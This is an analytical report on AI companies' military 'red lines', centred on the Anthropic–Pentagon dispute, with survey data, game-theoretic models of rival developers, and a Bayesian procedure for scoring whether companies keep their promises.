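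The refusal gives almost no reason to trust the rest of Anthropic's usage policy. In the same talks the company agreed to give up most of its restrictions, so a customer with enough influence can apparently negotiate any limit that Anthropic hasn't singled out as a red line. If Michael is right that the company would have considered exceptions to its red lines by phone, even those were more flexible than they sounded. But Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, so the offer may have been much vaguer than Michael remembers.

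If Anthropic drops one of its two red lines in the next few years, it will probably be the one on autonomous weapons, because better models weaken the case for that limit but not the objection to mass surveillance, which rests on democratic values. Outsiders could then ask to see the tests behind the decision.

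## How do governments, customers and rivals respond to a red line?

Evidence that a company will hold to a red line attracts some audiences and puts off others. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's limits as a defect in the product, and rival companies took the work. The public is least comfortable with weapons that kill without human control, but accepts most other military uses of AI. Foreign governments have little reason to rely on one company's refusal, because the United States can get a similar model from another company.

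### Why a firm red line can cost a supplier the contract

A military buyer that may later want a forbidden use has reason to prefer a supplier it expects to give way. If the Pentagon had expected Anthropic to back down, it could have signed a contract with both limits in it and pressed the company to drop them later. Anthropic's product therefore became less valuable to the Pentagon as the company's commitment to the limits became more convincing.

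Under Secretary Michael said on a podcast in early March that he needed "a reliable, steady partner" for autonomous systems, someone "who's not going to wig out in the middle", SecurityWeek reported. The military wants to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and to underwater vehicles. Michael expected to need a supplier's help as the technology matured, so he was judging Anthropic partly on work that the Pentagon didn't yet need.

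Thayer (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the military depends on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

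The clearer a red line is, the less uncertainty it creates. Suppose a clear ban covers 2 percent of the tasks an army might give a model. The army's planners know which tasks those are and can buy another tool for them. If vague wording leaves another 10 percent in doubt, the planners need a second tool for 12 percent of the work, or must accept that the first one may fail them on the doubtful tasks. A company can make its red line much less of a burden on the buyer, without weakening it, by settling the doubtful cases in advance. That wouldn't satisfy an official who thinks the supplier should have no say.

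According to Finviz, Michael imagined a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States less than 90 seconds to respond, which allows little time for human decisions. His example is a good argument for automatic missile defence, which navies have used for decades in guns that fire at incoming missiles by themselves once a crew switches them on. It is a weaker argument against Anthropic's limit, because those guns work without a general-purpose language model, and one sentence in a contract could exempt missile defence.

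Fortune (2026) reported that Michael also worried a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. Any supplier could do that, whatever limits it publishes. A developer planning sabotage would have good reason to accept its customer's terms without complaint, so an open argument over terms is, if anything, slightly reassuring.

Buyers have ordinary ways to protect themselves against a supplier that stops cooperating. Bowne (2023) interviewed 15 business leaders at AI companies for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. A few praised the Pentagon's growing use of software escrow, which protects the supplier's intellectual property but gives the government access if the supplier goes out of business. With Claude Gov, the Pentagon already had more protection than escrow offers, because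 it held a copy that Anthropic couldn't switch off.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon and its supporters also argue that the president and Congress should decide how the country defends itself, because voters elect them and do not elect the heads of AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) described Anthropic's executives as demanding "veto power" over the use of their technology. If one company made the only good model, its terms would work like a law that voters had no say in passing and could not repeal.

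People who like Anthropic's two limits can test this argument by imagining a limit they dislike. For example, a developer's owners might believe the United States should not defend Taiwan and refuse to let the military use their model to plan its defense. Many of Anthropic's supporters would probably say this decision belongs to elected officials. They would then need to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons.

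Their usual answer is that the buyer can go elsewhere. A company that won't supply a particular use is declining a deal, as suppliers routinely do. Several of the people Bowne interviewed said their companies wouldn't accept Pentagon contracts that gave the government unlimited rights to their intellectual property, and one called such a demand an easy "no bid". Few people would accuse those companies of dictating defence policy. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, observed that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing channels. The Pentagon instead used the rarely invoked supply chain law.

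How well a government can respond to a red line depends on its alternatives. Fortune (2026) reported in February that removing Claude could take months. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that by September, Michael had confirmed that 90 percent of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic. The Pentagon had other suppliers, but it needed about six months to move most of the work to them. A commander in the middle of a war could fairly complain about a supplier that left overnight, but Anthropic had offered to help with the move.

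If every capable developer refused a military use, the government would have no other supplier, and a handful of executives would have decided the matter for the whole country. The democratic objection to red lines would therefore be strongest if all the labs adopted the same ones, as some people want. Congress could still fund a government model or pass a law requiring companies to provide their models for that use. Either would take a public vote in Congress, which seems a reasonable requirement for overriding a limit that the whole industry shares.

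Defenders of the red lines also reply that the law lags behind the technology, as it does with purchased location data. If Congress has never considered a use, its legality doesn't show that voters' representatives approve of it. Congress also didn't vote for the Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule, which Hegseth issued in a memorandum. The democratic argument therefore supports a decision by Congress more than one by the secretary.

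This reply justifies only a temporary limit, though. A company could promise to keep its ban on analysing purchased data until Congress legislates on the subject, and to follow the law after that. That would be hard to call a veto. No large developer seems to have made such a promise, perhaps because a company that objects to mass surveillance on principle would still object after Congress allowed it.

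Human control can also protect democracy from its own leaders. A president who wants the army to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey, and some may refuse. Weapons that need no soldiers would remove that obstacle. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) notes that Anthropic's proposed terms partly address this danger because they keep a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike. Leaving the question of human control to elected officials can't be a complete answer, since the worry is what an elected official might do.

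Judges have given these arguments little weight. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the D.C. Circuit weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war when it declined to suspend the designation in April. That comparison made it easy to rule for the Pentagon, but it left out the people the limits protect.

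### Can a company's limit reassure a foreign government?

By itself, a company's limit can do little to reassure a foreign government. Patell and Guest write about promises between states, but much of their reasoning also applies to company red lines.

The government can buy from several companies, so an adversary has to consider whether any of them would help. Suppose a foreign planner believes that each of five American developers has an 80 percent chance of refusing to help with fully autonomous weapons, and that each decides independently. The chance that all five refuse is then only 33 percent. Even if each had a 95 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse would be 77 percent. The government might also compel a company to supply its model, or adapt a model that anyone can download.

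Foreign officials may not see much difference between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. If Hassabis is right about the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google, the company was then under one of the strictest military bans in the industry. The Chinese researchers may not have known about the ban, or may not have believed it.

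According to Patell and Guest, an adversary would also need to verify that the AI systems it can see won't help to attack it and that no others are hidden from it, both of which are very hard. A paragraph on a company's website doesn't help with either, and neither does a classified contract that bans a use if the adversary can't read it.

The published red lines also leave out most of what a rival state fears, including foreign intelligence work and, in Anthropic's case, offensive hacking. This is understandable, because a company's American customers and staff would probably care less about a broken promise to foreigners than about one to themselves. Patell and Guest similarly doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

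The dispute may even have alarmed foreign governments. They saw the Pentagon threaten a valued supplier to get a limit on fully autonomous weapons removed, while the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in using them without human involvement. Signalling theory suggests that an analyst in Beijing would give more weight to the threat than to the denial, which carried no risk. By making the threat, the Pentagon risked losing a model that the military was using and soon afterwards relied on in a war.

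Patell and Guest are more hopeful about partial reassurance. An adversary is unlikely to be certain that AI can give the United States overwhelming power, that the United States will get there first or that it would abuse the advantage. A little reassurance might therefore be enough to keep the adversary from attacking first. The restraint might also need to last only until the adversary catches up. On this view, a refusal that delays a weapon for six months could help, although the delay would have to be visible from abroad.

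A limit on the government would reassure an adversary more than a limit on a single supplier. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could revise Directive 3000.09, though they warn that a revision might look like a sign that new AI weapons were coming. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its models to behave. A company could do this itself. A foreign government could read that promise more easily than a contract, but it still couldn't tell whether the version of the model inside a military network followed it.

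### What the public thinks about military AI

The best evidence on public opinion comes from January 2026, just before the dispute became front-page news. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and how much the AI decided.

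| What the AI does | Without lethal force | With lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a decision | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for air strikes |
| Proposes actions to people | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

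In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones on average, and rated the system that kills by itself lowest. Removing the human lowered support much more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. The gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was smaller in China and Taiwan, where support for military AI was generally higher.

Support for the autonomous system was low, but on average respondents did not reject it outright. Its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper also gives the middle as 3.5, which doesn't fit a scale that starts at 1.) The question described a defence system, and the researchers expect that an attacking weapon would have received less support. An average near 4 could mean that most people don't mind much, or that large groups feel strongly on opposite sides. Strong feelings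 would matter more to a company, because a small group that cares enough to cancel subscriptions can cost it more than a large group that mildly disapproves.

The strongest predictor of a person's support for the six uses taken together was how good they thought AI was for society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 more points of support. Hawkish views on the use of force came next, at 0.17. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses as a whole, but it clearly lowered support for the autonomous lethal system. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to military uses. They may think their country needs a technology that powerful, but one survey isn't enough to establish that.

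These results put the public's main objection close to where Anthropic and OpenAI drew their lines on weapons, and give companies little reason to go further. Critics who say that those lines would still allow a weapon that is 99 percent autonomous would have to persuade people who, on average, don't much mind AI that picks targets for a human to approve. The researchers didn't ask about domestic surveillance or about who should set the limits, and someone who dislikes autonomous weapons may still think the government should set them.

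### What users and business customers did

Some users did respond in March. The clearest sign is that Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart on the weekend after the ban. But the chart counts new downloads over a short period. It doesn't measure how many people paid for Claude, kept using it or deleted a rival's app, and many people keep more than one chatbot on their phones.

As a rough estimate, if a million people had downloaded Claude because of the dispute and one in 20 had bought a $20 monthly subscription, Anthropic would have gained $12 million a year. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $100 million a year. Consumer goodwill on that scale wouldn't make up for a lost contract, though it might help with things that are worth more, such as hiring.

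Individual users can hurt a company that accepts military work mainly by complaining publicly. OpenAI amended its agreement within days, long before anyone could have known how many customers had left permanently.

A business customer often has less freedom to act on its opinion of a red line. A defence contractor may admire Anthropic's position and still stop using Claude, because the surviving designation keeps Claude out of its Pentagon work.

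### Two games between rival developers

A rival can respond to a red line by refusing the same work or by taking it. Two simple games show why the choice depends on what a company gains from being the only supplier. In both games, two developers each decide whether to supply AI for the forbidden use. The payoffs cover everything a company cares about, including money, reputation, staff and its owners' views about the weapon.

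| Your company's choice | Rival refuses | Rival supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 5 | 0 |
| Supply, first game | 6 | 3 |
| Supply, second game | 4 | 3 |

In the first game, each company does better by supplying, whatever its rival does. It gets 6 instead of 5 if the rival refuses, and 3 instead of 0 if the rival supplies. Both therefore supply and get 3 each, although they would get 5 each if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A signal from the rival can't help, because even a company certain its rival would refuse would still supply and get 6.

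In the second game, a company that supplies alone gets 4, perhaps because some of its engineers and customers leave for the rival that refused. It now does better to refuse if it expects the rival to refuse, but it should still supply if it expects the rival to supply. Mutual refusal and mutual supply are both stable, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

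In the second game, a company also has reason to refuse only if it is confident enough that its rival will refuse too. If p is the chance that the rival refuses, refusing earns 5p on average and supplying earns 4p + 3(1 − p), so refusing is better only when p is above 75 percent. A company that puts that chance at 60 percent will therefore supply, even though it would prefer that neither company supplied.

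A credible promise can close that gap. Suppose a company has no idea at first whether its rival will refuse, so p is 50 percent, and any rival that means to refuse will publicly promise to do so. By Bayes' rule, the promise lifts p above 75 percent only if fewer than one in three of the rivals that mean to supply would make the same promise. A paragraph on a website probably fails that test, but a promise backed by a large deposit, or one the company has already kept when doing so hurt it, might pass.

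More rivals make refusal harder. With five developers, each must be 75 percent sure that the other four will all refuse, or about 93 percent sure of each one if it judges them separately. The arrangement fails if everybody expects even one developer to supply.

Companies can do better in the first game if they play it repeatedly. Each can refuse until the other supplies, then always supply after that. With these payoffs, refusing is worthwhile if each company values the next contract at least a third as much as the present one. But if a company can hide its deal for one round, as classified contracts make easy, that threshold rises to 58 percent, because the company gets the payoff of 6 twice before the other finds out.

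American developers can't simply agree among themselves to refuse certain military uses, because competition law can treat an agreement between competitors not to sell to a customer as an illegal boycott. Separate public promises are legally safer, which is another reason it matters whether rivals believe them.

### Which game did the developers play in 2026?

On the surface, 2026 looks like the first game. OpenAI's agreement was dated 27 February, the day of the ban on Anthropic. Google followed in April, and the Pentagon's deals of 1 May included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and xAI's owner, SpaceX. Small Wars Journal, arguing against Anthropic's position, concludes that American companies that opt out hand the work to foreign developers or to domestic competitors with weaker commitments, and cites the quick move to OpenAI as an example.

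That evidence is weaker than it looks because the second game predicts the same behaviour. xAI had accepted "all lawful uses" terms by the time OpenAI signed, so OpenAI knew that at least one rival would supply the Pentagon. In both games, a company that knows this does better by supplying too. The Pentagon's later partners were even surer that a rival would supply. The two games predict different behaviour only for a company that expects every capable rival to refuse, and no company was in that position in 2026.

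Companies could also supply the military under agreed limits, an option that neither game includes. OpenAI did this and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. It may have wanted a common standard, or to look less opportunistic. No common standard followed. Google reportedly accepted restrictions that the government doesn't have to follow, and xAI has announced none. Small Wars Journal's warning about weaker commitments fits those deals better than it fits OpenAI's.

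Anthropic doesn't fit either game, since both give the worst result to a company that refuses alone. It refused when xAI had already accepted, and kept refusing after OpenAI, Google and the others had signed. It must have valued refusing alone at more than 3, whether for reasons of conscience or of business. Refusing alone did not ruin it. In November, after its rivals had signed, it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

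Meanwhile, the Pentagon was making refusal less attractive to other companies. Suppose the threat of a designation lowers the payoff for refusing alone by another 2, from 0 to −2. In the second game, a company would then need to be 83 percent sure that its rival would also refuse, up from 75 percent. The threat works best against the first company to refuse. If all the leading developers refused together, the Pentagon could hardly exclude them all and still have a good model, but none of them wanted to risk refusing alone.

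### How much do AI firms mind military work?

Which of the two games applies depends on whether a company gains more than it loses by being the only supplier. Bowne's survey of 111 people at AI companies of many sizes suggests that most AI firms would expect to gain. Nearly 65 percent of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with the Pentagon using their product for lethal purposes, and about 11 percent were uncomfortable. Fewer than 4 percent agreed or strongly agreed that a Pentagon contract would harm their company's image.

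None of the 15 people he interviewed called ethics a "deal breaker". They complained far more about slow purchasing, unfamiliar rules and the government's claims on their intellectual property. Several valued a Pentagon contract as a recommendation to other customers, reasoning that a product the military trusts must be secure. For such a company, being the only supplier brings a bonus, as in the first game. Others had limits on what they would supply. Someone from a large firm would sell the military the equivalent of cars but might not build it tanks, and several start-ups ruled out lethal uses even under human control. One interviewee feared that lethal use could close off the commercial market.

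Bowne finished this work, a doctoral thesis, in early 2023 while serving in the American armed forces. People willing to answer his questions may have been friendlier to the military than average, and he asked about lethal use in general, not autonomous weapons specifically. Most of the companies were also unlike OpenAI or Google, which compete for a few hundred researchers who can work almost anywhere. Such a developer has more to lose from being the only one to supply the military.

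Those researchers took Anthropic's side in public. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting the company while their own employers were selling to the Pentagon. Signing a court document under one's own name is riskier than signing an internal petition, which suggests they felt strongly. But signing a brief is a smaller step than resigning, and the staff letter at Google in April didn't stop the classified deal. Staff can turn the first game into the second only if enough of them would move to the company that refused.

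The employees' brief could still help their own employers refuse later, because it attacked the punishment for refusing. Trade associations joined in with TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April. A company doesn't have to share Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons to worry about a law that lets the Pentagon blacklist a supplier over contract terms. It may want the Pentagon's business today and still want the option to turn some of it down next year. If the full court rehears the case and Anthropic wins, a company that refuses alone will again lose little more than the contract, and the next developer that considers refusing will need less confidence that its rivals will do the same.

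## How can a company's record be scored fairly?

A fair score gives a company credit for keeping a promise only if the company had a strong reason to break it and outsiders could have found out. It also shows how much the company promised, because a company that sets no limits can't break any. Nobody seems to have published such a score for military use, but researchers have scored AI companies on other promises, and their work shows which methods to copy and which mistakes to expect.

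### What the existing scorecards measure

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and labeling AI-made images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits them into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a passage from the original text. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

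None of the 30 questions concerns military customers. The closest one is whether a company reports the uses for which its model is inappropriate, and every company except Apple got that point. OpenAI got it even though it had deleted its ban on "military and warfare" in January 2024, well within the period the researchers examined. A company earns the point by publishing a list of unsuitable uses, even if it has removed some uses from that list.

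The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded the companies on that evidence. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The July edition added a heading for military use, which covers what a company supplies to armed forces and the policies and safeguards that govern that work.

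But no company has a grade for military use alone. The experts graded whole domains, and military use is one of nine headings in the Current Harms domain, alongside user privacy and results on safety benchmarks. If an expert gave all nine the same weight, military use would make up one fifty-fourth of a company's overall grade. Improving from the worst possible military record to one that earned an A would then add 0.07 points to the overall grade. OpenAI trails Anthropic by 0.38. The experts could choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the military record counted.

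Grades can also be hard to compare between editions. OpenAI's average of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, so it got a C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives the grade as a C, although one sentence of the index still has it as a C+. The index marks the C as a fall from the previous edition. But between the two editions the institute added two headings to Current Harms, on military use and on safety incidents, so part of the fall may come from the new headings and not from anything OpenAI did.

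Other scorers have tracked the promises that 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a policy by February 2025 on how it would measure and limit severe risks from its models. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 had missed at least part of the commitment. Its best grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. Four more companies have signed since, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 that had published a policy by December 2025.

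*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those 12 policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, disclose that it had helped G42, which came third, to write its policy.

The Midas Project's announcement calls these documents "red line" policies, but the red lines in them are dangerous model abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. These red lines don't limit what a customer may do. A company could get full marks and still sell its model for any military purpose.

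| Scorecard | Evidence | Who scored | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The companies' own publications, to the end of 2024 | Two researchers separately, then the whole team where they disagreed | Not covered |
| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, press reports and survey answers from five of the nine companies, to 3 June 2026 | Seven outside experts, whose grades the institute averaged | One heading of 37, without a grade of its own |
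| The Midas Project | Mainly the published policies | Its own staff | Not the subject |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of the policies only | Two researchers, who divided the criteria between them, and two reviewers | Not the subject |

### How a score can mislead

A company can appear to have kept a promise that was never tested. In the White House study, the highest-scoring commitment, at 92 percent, was labelling AI-made audio and images. Fourteen companies got full marks for it, but many of them had no models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to label. The eight companies that did have such models averaged 84 percent. Similarly, a start-up that no army has ever approached will have a clean record on autonomous weapons.

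A simple count of broken promises favors companies that promise little. xAI can't have broken a military red line, since it doesn't seem to have published one. When Google deleted its 2018 bans in 2025, work they had ruled out stopped counting as a breach, which improved its future record on this measure. A scorer can prevent this by keeping withdrawn promises in the record, and by reporting how broad a company's promises are separately from how well it keeps them. A single combined figure would hide the difference between a company that promised a lot and broke some of it and one that promised little and kept it.

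Classified contracts hide breaches, so a company with no reported breaches may still have crossed its red lines. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. The companies themselves may not know whether a breach has happened on a classified network. Scorers should therefore often enter "unknown" on a military scorecard, and one who never does is probably guessing.

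Scores based on companies' disclosures also reward them for publishing more. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. The six may well behave better, but they also have more people to write reports, and the forum publishes guidance meant partly to help members meet such commitments. Stelling and colleagues warn that a careful company with sparse documents could score below a careless one with detailed documents. Scores also depend heavily on which evidence the scorer considers. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 percent to 20, because Meta's policy was more explicit. AI Lab Watch, a tracker that also considered research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5.

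Openness can count against a company as well. According to the Future of Life Institute, its experts explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, and criticised its "questionable military engagements". Anthropic's Pentagon work is also by far the best documented, because of the lawsuits. As far as outsiders can tell, Google and xAI have accepted weaker limits than Anthropic, but the experts made no similar comment on either. If scorers penalise only the conduct they can see, companies learn to disclose less.

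### A procedure for military promises

The following six steps deal with most of these problems. "Coding" here means putting each promise into one of a few categories.

1. **Archive the dated text.** Save each policy, speech or contract extract with its date and source, because companies overwrite their web pages. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents, includes the date on which its editors collected their copy and refers readers to the official version.
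2. **Split the text into checkable claims.** Each claim should specify a use, a customer and what the company will do. Keep the company's own words, as Wang and colleagues did. If a claim depends on a phrase such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", mark it as uncheckable.
3. **Record every change.** Put the old and new wording side by side, with the date, the company's reason and whether it announced the change.
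4. **Mark the tests.** A test needs a customer who wanted the forbidden use, or permission for it, and a company that knew refusing would hurt. Several refusals in one negotiation normally make one test.
5. **Look for evidence of breach.** Search court records, released contracts, staff accounts and the press as well as the company's website. Then code each tested promise as kept, broken, withdrawn or unknown.
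6. **Have two people code independently.** Publish their first answers along with the final ones.

The original text matters because summaries can misstate it. The Future of Life Institute writes that xAI is committed to deploying military AI "without ideological constraints", but its grading sheet attributes that phrase to Hegseth, who was describing what the Pentagon wanted. The sheet also dates the Pentagon's formal designation of Anthropic to 5–6 March, but court records show that Hegseth signed it on 3 March. Events moved so fast that week that a two-day error could reverse the apparent order of cause and effect.

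Recording changes also helps keep readers from applying an old score to a new policy. Stelling and colleagues ranked Anthropic first, at 34 percent, based on the May 2025 version of its scaling policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with one that no longer promised a pause, so the 34 percent applies to a policy the company has withdrawn. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their policies without a clear justification, and they note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes.

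Scorers should decide what counts as a test of a company's promise before they look at how it turned out. Otherwise they will tend to count the cases where the company refused and dismiss those where it gave in as policy updates. OpenAI, for example, called its 2024 policy rewrite a clarification. If the Pentagon or a defence contractor was already offering work that the old ban excluded, OpenAI faced a test and withdrew its promise.

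A company's own assessment is weak evidence of whether it has broken its commitments. Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce no credit for a bounty programme that rewards people who find security flaws, because the company had not specified that the programme covered AI systems. A score based only on policies can also miss what a company does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report, after committing in its safety framework to share test results.

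Even careful scorers disagree. The two scorers in the White House study gave the same answer for 363 of the 480 combinations of company and question, or 75.6 percent. About half the answers were yes, so random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, and the scorers' agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to vague commitments. Military promises are at least as vague, so a first round of scoring them might produce no more agreement.

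Publishing each answer also lets readers find mistakes. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. Their detailed table shows that the whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks there but zero in the text.

### Estimating what happens at the next test

A list of tests can be turned into an estimate of whether the company will keep its promise next time. Suppose the company has some fixed probability of keeping this kind of promise whenever a customer tests it. An observer who knows nothing about the company treats every value of that probability, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If the company has then kept its promise k times in n tests, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it will keep the promise at the next test as

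(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula works as if the observer had already seen the company keep its promise in one test and break it in another. After the real tests, the likelihood of each value p is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), and the formula gives the average of that distribution. The table also gives the chance that the company keeps its promise in all of the next three tests, because a red line has to hold every time.

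| Tests so far | Promises kept | Chance of keeping the next | Chance of keeping all of the next three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 20% |
| 3 | 3 | 4/5 | 57% |
| 8 | 8 | 9/10 | 75% |

The formula doesn't include time, so a company that made a promise eight years ago and has never faced a test still scores 50 percent, where it started. A company needs eight kept promises in a row to reach 90 percent, and no AI company is likely to face that many serious military tests in the next few years.

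With so few tests, a company's score depends heavily on the scorer's starting assumption. A sceptic might start at 25 percent, as if she had seen the company keep one promise and break three. One kept promise would move her to 40 percent. An admirer who started at 75 percent would move to 80 percent. They would still be 40 points apart, so a scorer should publish the starting assumption with the result.

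As in the pledge model, a clean record means much less if breaches can stay hidden. If outsiders would hear of only one breach in five, three tests without a reported breach raise the estimated chance that the company will keep its pledge from 50 percent to only about 56 percent. Three tests verified to be free of breaches would raise it to 80 percent. A public refusal should therefore count for much more in a scorecard than a year without reported breaches on a classified network.

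The formula also assumes that the tests are alike, but different kinds of promise may depend on different motives. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week that it dropped its pledge to pause development, so a scorer who had treated the two promises as interchangeable would have been badly wrong. A scorer can instead count a test of a related promise as a fraction of a test. If it counts as half, one kept promise gives 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent, and if it counts as a quarter, the result is about 56 percent. The fraction is a matter of judgement, so the scorer should choose it before seeing how it affects the score.

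A past refusal is also weaker evidence about a larger inducement, because a company may refuse a small offer and accept a large one. Suppose every company has a price, and an observer thinks one company's price is between $10 million and $100 billion, equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges. The company then turns down $100 million, which eliminates the lowest range. The observer should now think there is a 2/3 chance that it would refuse $1 billion and a 1/3 chance that it would refuse $10 billion. In this simple model, she can be sure it would refuse anything under $100 million. Coders should therefore record the size of the inducement for each test.

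### Scoring Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is a good case for testing the procedure, because the lawsuits have produced more evidence about it than exists for any other company's red line.

The archive starts in June 2024, when Anthropic announced exceptions for selected government agencies and said its restrictions on weapons would remain. It continues with Judge Lin's description of the Pentagon's terms as of January 2026, Amodei's statement of 26 February on "fully autonomous weapons", and Anthropic's March complaint. A coder should work from these texts rather than the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet, which says the two red lines had "never been included" in Anthropic's Pentagon contracts. Judge Lin found that the terms had always contained them. The quoted phrase is Amodei's, and he apparently meant that the two forbidden uses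 had never been included.

In the one change the texts show, Anthropic narrowed its restrictions on weapons for the Pentagon. The public learned how much it had narrowed them only during the dispute. The current limit can be divided into four claims.

| Claim | Was it tested? | Code | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will not sign terms that permit fully autonomous weapons | Yes, by the ultimatum of February 2026 | Kept | The draft contract of early March, which would show what wording Anthropic was ready to accept |
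| Anthropic will not knowingly supply Claude for such a weapon | No known request | Untested | Any private requests, and Anthropic's replies |
| No customer uses Claude to select and attack targets without a human | Outsiders can't tell | Unknown | Claude Gov's risk scores and the logs of Palantir's Maven platform |
| Anthropic will lift the limit only when the technology is reliable and proper guardrails exist | No | Untested | The standard of reliability that Anthropic would apply |

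Anthropic had a strong incentive to give way in the February test, since Hegseth was threatening business that it valued in the billions. The missing draft matters because Michael thought the two sides were "very close". If Anthropic had already agreed to soften the limit when the talks failed, a score of "kept" would be too generous.

For the third claim, the most serious public evidence concerns an attack on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. The Future of Life Institute cites Washington Post reporting that Claude, running inside Maven, may have been involved in the targeting. The institute puts the death toll at 175 to 180, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. When it finished collecting evidence in June, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied that Claude played a part, and the American military was still investigating. When reporters pressed Amodei about what appears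 to be the same strike, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

Amodei is right that a strike is within the red line if an officer approved it, whatever Claude contributed. But if he didn't know how the military had used Claude, he couldn't have known how much the officer had decided about this target. The third claim should be coded "unknown", and the strike isn't evidence that the promise held.

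When the institute's experts criticised Anthropic over Minab, they were judging harm, not whether the company kept its word. A company can contribute to a terrible outcome without breaking a narrow promise. Readers need both facts to judge whether a promise is any good, so a scorecard should report the harm next to the code for whether the promise was kept, and neither should affect the other.

For the first claim, one kept promise in one test gives a score of 2/3. Anthropic also continued to refuse after the appeals court ruled against it in September. A coder who counts that as a second test, because the company by then knew what refusing would lead to, would give it 3/4.

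A second coder could object that the first has scored the wrong promise. She might count the 2024 weapons restrictions, which Anthropic largely withdrew for the Pentagon, as one promise and the limit on autonomous weapons, which it kept, as another. The record is then one promise kept out of two, and the estimate is 1/2. Neither coder has made a mistake. Their scores differ because Anthropic singled out its red lines after it had loosened its other limits, and any company will choose as its red lines the limits it most wants to keep. To keep that choice out of the score, scorers should list the promises as they stood before the test began.

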